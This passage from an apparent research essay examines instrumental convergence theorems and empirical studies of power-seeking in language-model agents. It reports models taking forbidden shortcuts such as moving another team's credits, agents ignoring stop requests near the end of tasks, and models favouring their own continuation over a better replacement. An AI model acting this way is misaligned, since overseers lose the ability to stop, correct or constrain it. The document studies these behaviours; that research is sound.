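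These results could arise without a Dutch book. Someone whose agent sold a snowboard too cheaply may still have preferred the money to the snowboard, and Opus may have judged prices better or bargained harder. An experiment could give half of the Haiku agents a program that keeps each agent's prices consistent. If Opus agents earned less against those agents than against the other Haiku agents, incoherence would explain part of Opus's advantage.

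## Seeking resources, power and self-preservation when planning is costly

Money, computing power and time help an agent with almost any task. According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, agents with very different final goals will therefore tend to seek many of the same means, including resources, information and their own survival. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) developed its best-known versions. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave an extreme example, in which an agent might turn the whole planet, people included, into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

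Minsky's agent wants computing power because thinking is costly. Yet most of the formal work on the thesis concerns agents that plan for free.

### What optimal agents tend to do

Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total reward. Later rewards may be discounted by a factor of γ per step.

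Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well the agent can do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R* is the reward function, *V*\* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, and the expectation averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't influence that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

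Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2. If it can instead settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, its power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The theorem doesn't depend on this assumption about rewards. It compares each reward function with others that give the states the same rewards in a different order. Suppose the agent can shut down or settle permanently in one of nine other states. All ten rewards are different, and only the long-run average reward matters. Shutdown has the highest reward in a tenth of the possible orderings, and an optimal agent avoids it in the rest. More generally, if one set of final options contains a copy of another, aiming for the larger set is optimal in at least as many orderings as aiming for the smaller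 one.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to still apply. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the argument to agents that don't choose optimally, as long as changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices towards the larger set of options. An agent that couldn't work out how to reach those options under any goal wouldn't meet this condition.

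### Power without knowing the goal

Philosophers have questioned whether we can learn much about AI from such theorems. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in a more general setting. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events, and has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and asks what we could predict if we knew nothing else about its goals. To represent this ignorance, he draws the agent's utilities at random, treating all outcomes alike.

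If one choice keeps open every option that another does, and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. The agent is almost certain to take it if doing so lets the agent make any outcome it likes somewhat more probable than before. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can have this effect, though he admits that this is an idealisation. Survival usually increases power too, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing.

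Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict what agents will choose in all of them. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving about 8 percent for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and likes the other nine equally should rule out the one it dislikes. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance to 25 percent, because ruling out a different outcome would raise it to only 11 percent.

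Near-absolute power avoids this problem, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome is in a good position to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. We may learn little from it about agents in a world where many others have comparable strength and seeking power is risky.

This way of measuring power also treats computation as free. Suppose a door opens for anyone who types in the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. Typing them in is one of the agent's available actions, so by Tarsney's measure the agent can already open the door, and a faster computer wouldn't help. In practice, the agent can't open it without finding the factors. A limited agent's power therefore depends on which options it can find, as well as which ones exist.

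### From useful to likely

An agent might not pursue something even if it would be useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims: that certain means would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue those means, and that they will pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Only the last supports the argument that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

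He also objects to counting reward functions. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent could never leave. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most orderings of the rewards favour going there. Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would realise that these states are all much alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, even with ordinary shutdown.

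Reordering the rewards also doesn't show how easily an agent could have had different values, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values by shuffling them. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but that doesn't mean the person came close to becoming one.

Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who predicts catastrophe from the theorem alone. They don't undermine Tarsney's results, because he doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. To predict what those systems will do, we need evidence about their training and behaviour. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine having the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving people tumours for research. But this is weak evidence, because what models say they prefer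 doesn't reliably predict how they act.

### Two opposite effects of computation costs

If computation is costly, an agent has a further reason to want more computing power, because a faster machine can raise the best payoff it can achieve. It also has a reason to want better algorithms and stored results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that models of idealised agents leave out the savings from doing a computation once and reusing it. Its example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and has no use for notes or shortcuts in its own thinking. Such aids are useful to a limited agent with almost any goal.

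But an agent also needs computation to find ways of getting these things. Suppose that searching for a way to get more computing power costs 2, succeeds with probability 0.3, and then saves 5 on each task. The expected gain over *n* tasks is

0.3 × 5 × *n* − 2 = 1.5*n* − 2.

With one task, the agent loses 0.5 on average by searching. With two it gains 1, and with five it gains 5.5. An agent that will do only one task should therefore do it without searching, even though more computing power would be useful.

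If the agent doesn't know how many tasks it will do, but there is a fixed chance after each one that the operator ends its work, the search is worthwhile if that chance is below 75 percent, because the agent can then expect to do more than 4/3 tasks. The search is also worthwhile if a thousand copies of the agent do one task each and can all use what one of them finds. It then gains 1,498 in total, though a copy that cared only about its own task still wouldn't search.

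Cheaper computation doesn't necessarily make searching more attractive. If a search uses computation and success only saves computation, halving the price of computation halves both the cost and the saving, so the agent should make the same decision as before. Cheaper computation does favour searching if success brings something else, such as money.

Long plans are harder to find than short ones. An agent with ten possible actions at each step has a thousand possible three-step plans, a million six-step plans and a billion nine-step plans. If checking one plan costs a thousandth of a cent, checking them all costs 1 cent, $10 and $10,000. Good planners avoid most of this work by considering only promising plans, but they need to know what a promising plan looks like. Language models are trained on text about loans, cloud accounts and backups, so they may need very little thought to find familiar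 ways of getting resources, but they would need much more to find a long plan unlike anything in their training.

If the computation needed for planning were all that mattered, we should expect agents to seek resources mainly when the method is obvious or the benefits will last for many tasks. But agents could also seek resources out of habits learned in training. If taking extra resources was often rewarded there, the developer has already used the computation needed to find that behaviour, and the agent can repeat it without working out why it helps.

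### Whether limited agents protect their goals

An agent may try to rewrite its own program to get better algorithms, but doing so could also change its goals. Omohundro argued that a rational agent would avoid changing its goals, because a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve the current ones. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its current goals.

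Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this no longer holds if the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal. Their agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and can replace its entire policy at any time. They calculate how much future utility an agent could lose, at worst, from step *t* onwards:

| Flaw | Worst-case loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
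|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.1 at step 23, 10 at step 67 |
| Utilities wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Beliefs wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.7 at any step |

The agent could have earned at most 10 from any step onwards, so an agent that chooses imperfectly may lose everything by step 67. Because ε stands for a different kind of error in each row, the important difference is whether the loss grows. The loss also doesn't grow if the agent's only flaw is discounting the future too steeply.

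The growth comes from discounting. At the start, a loss of 1 from step 45 onwards counts for only about 0.01. An agent whose choices can be off by 0.01 might therefore switch to a program that does well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. Agents with wrong beliefs or utilities, by contrast, choose perfectly by their own standards, so they never make a change that looks worse to them.

An agent that stops thinking early to save computation will sometimes make slightly worse choices, so the row with growing losses applies to it. More careful thought reduces the error, but the precision needed to limit losses at later steps rises quickly. To keep the worst-case loss at step 100 below 1, the initial choice would have to be within about 0.00003 of the best.

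Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will perform this badly. Their model lets the agent make any change it chooses and includes no people who could correct it. Still, the result weakens the prediction that capable agents will keep their goals. A limited agent has a reason to protect its goals but may fail. This isn't reassuring, because an agent that starts with good goals can lose them too.

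A simple rule against self-modification would prevent the growing loss and take almost no computation to follow. But the agent would also have to give up faster algorithms, which were a reason to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself, and note that its reasoning about this could contain the same errors.

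### How often language-model agents take resources

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks in simulated workplaces. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team, using someone else's account to run a job on better hardware, or disabling the controls that were about to end a training run. The rules prohibited the shortcut in most versions of the tasks. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent.

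Models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs in the basic version and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure couldn't work. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it about 8 percent of the time if it helped with the task and 0.5 percent if it didn't. So usefulness influences these choices, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

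Shortcuts were rare when the official procedure worked, perhaps because planning an alternative takes computation. Models completed 98.9 percent of those tasks, so they had little to gain by looking for one. In 74 of the 83 runs where a review confirmed that the shortcut served the task, the agent had tried the official procedure first. But a satisficer would behave the same way, and so would an agent that follows rules until they stop it from finishing.

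The differences between models are also hard to explain by the difficulty of planning. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one task where the official route was blocked, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team's budget, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both had the same transfer tool, so difficulty finding the shortcut probably wasn't why GPT-5.5 held back.

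*SysAdmin* (2026) reports even lower rates. A language model that reviewed the agents' behaviour found power-seeking of some kind in 1.82 percent of cases, resource acquisition in 0.87 percent and self-preservation in 0.34 percent. These rates may be overestimates, since people who checked 51 of the cases flagged as power-seeking considered 11 harmless.

### Whether agents stop when told to

A longer task gives an agent more opportunity to benefit from staying in operation, but an agent near the end of a task may resist stopping because it has little left to do. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop at different points in recorded programming work. They ran 63,000 tests, using seven models and six requests on 150 tasks and sessions. The agents could check whether a request really came from their operator.

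Agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions. On SWE-bench, the rate rose from 0.3 percent near the start of the record to 1.2 percent near the end, where agents more often said that they had nearly finished. This would make sense if they were weighing how little work was left. But on Terminal-Bench the rate peaked at 4.5 percent around the middle and fell to 1.9 percent at the end, and in the developers' sessions it hardly changed. Position in a record also doesn't measure how much work remains.

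One of the requests told the agent that it had used 95 percent of its token budget and had to stop. Some agents treated this as a deadline. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In separate tests where agents couldn't check who had sent a request, this one had the highest non-compliance rate, at 20.6 percent on SWE-bench and 31.1 percent on Terminal-Bench. An agent that hurries to finish before its tokens run out is responding to a limit on computation, and it may be disobeying an instruction without trying to keep itself running for any later purpose.

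Biyani and colleagues tested only whether agents stop after they receive a request to stop. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would count as compliant. Planning that persuasion would take more steps than planning to ignore a request, so the effect of planning costs might be easier to see in a test that included it.

### Longer reasoning and self-preservation

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, varied how much models reasoned. They asked 23 models whether to replace an AI system with one that scored up to 5 percentage points better on average. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores. The self-preservation rate is the percentage of cases in which a model recommended keeping the existing system in the first role and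 replacing it in the second.

GPT-OSS-20B had a rate of 69.8 percent with low reasoning effort, 54.8 percent with medium effort and 37.9 percent with high effort. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3-8B reduced its rate from 85.6 to 41.6 percent. A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25 percent, so part of each figure could be noise. A model's answers had no effect on whether it stayed in use, so the test may also measure how readily a model argues for the role it has been given.

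Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found the opposite tendency in one of the models they tested, Claude Sonnet 4. They asked models about matters such as their own survival and varied how much reasoning they requested before each answer. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The two results are compatible, because longer reasoning could make a model both more consistent between roles and more willing to express a wish to survive. Neither experiment shows what the models would do to avoid an actual shutdown.

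Migliarini et al. and Gema et al. varied how much the models reasoned, but not its cost to them. Wiedermann-Möller et al. and Biyani et al. varied neither. So none of these four experiments isolates the effect of computation costs on whether models seek resources or avoid shutdown.

The search for more computing power described earlier could be such a test. The experimenter would tell an agent the price of searching, the chance of success and whether one task or five would benefit. An agent that weighs these factors should search at a price of 2 only if five tasks would benefit, and shouldn't search even for five tasks if the price is above 7.5. An agent that takes extra resources out of habit, or only when it can't finish its task without them, would ignore both the price and the number of tasks.
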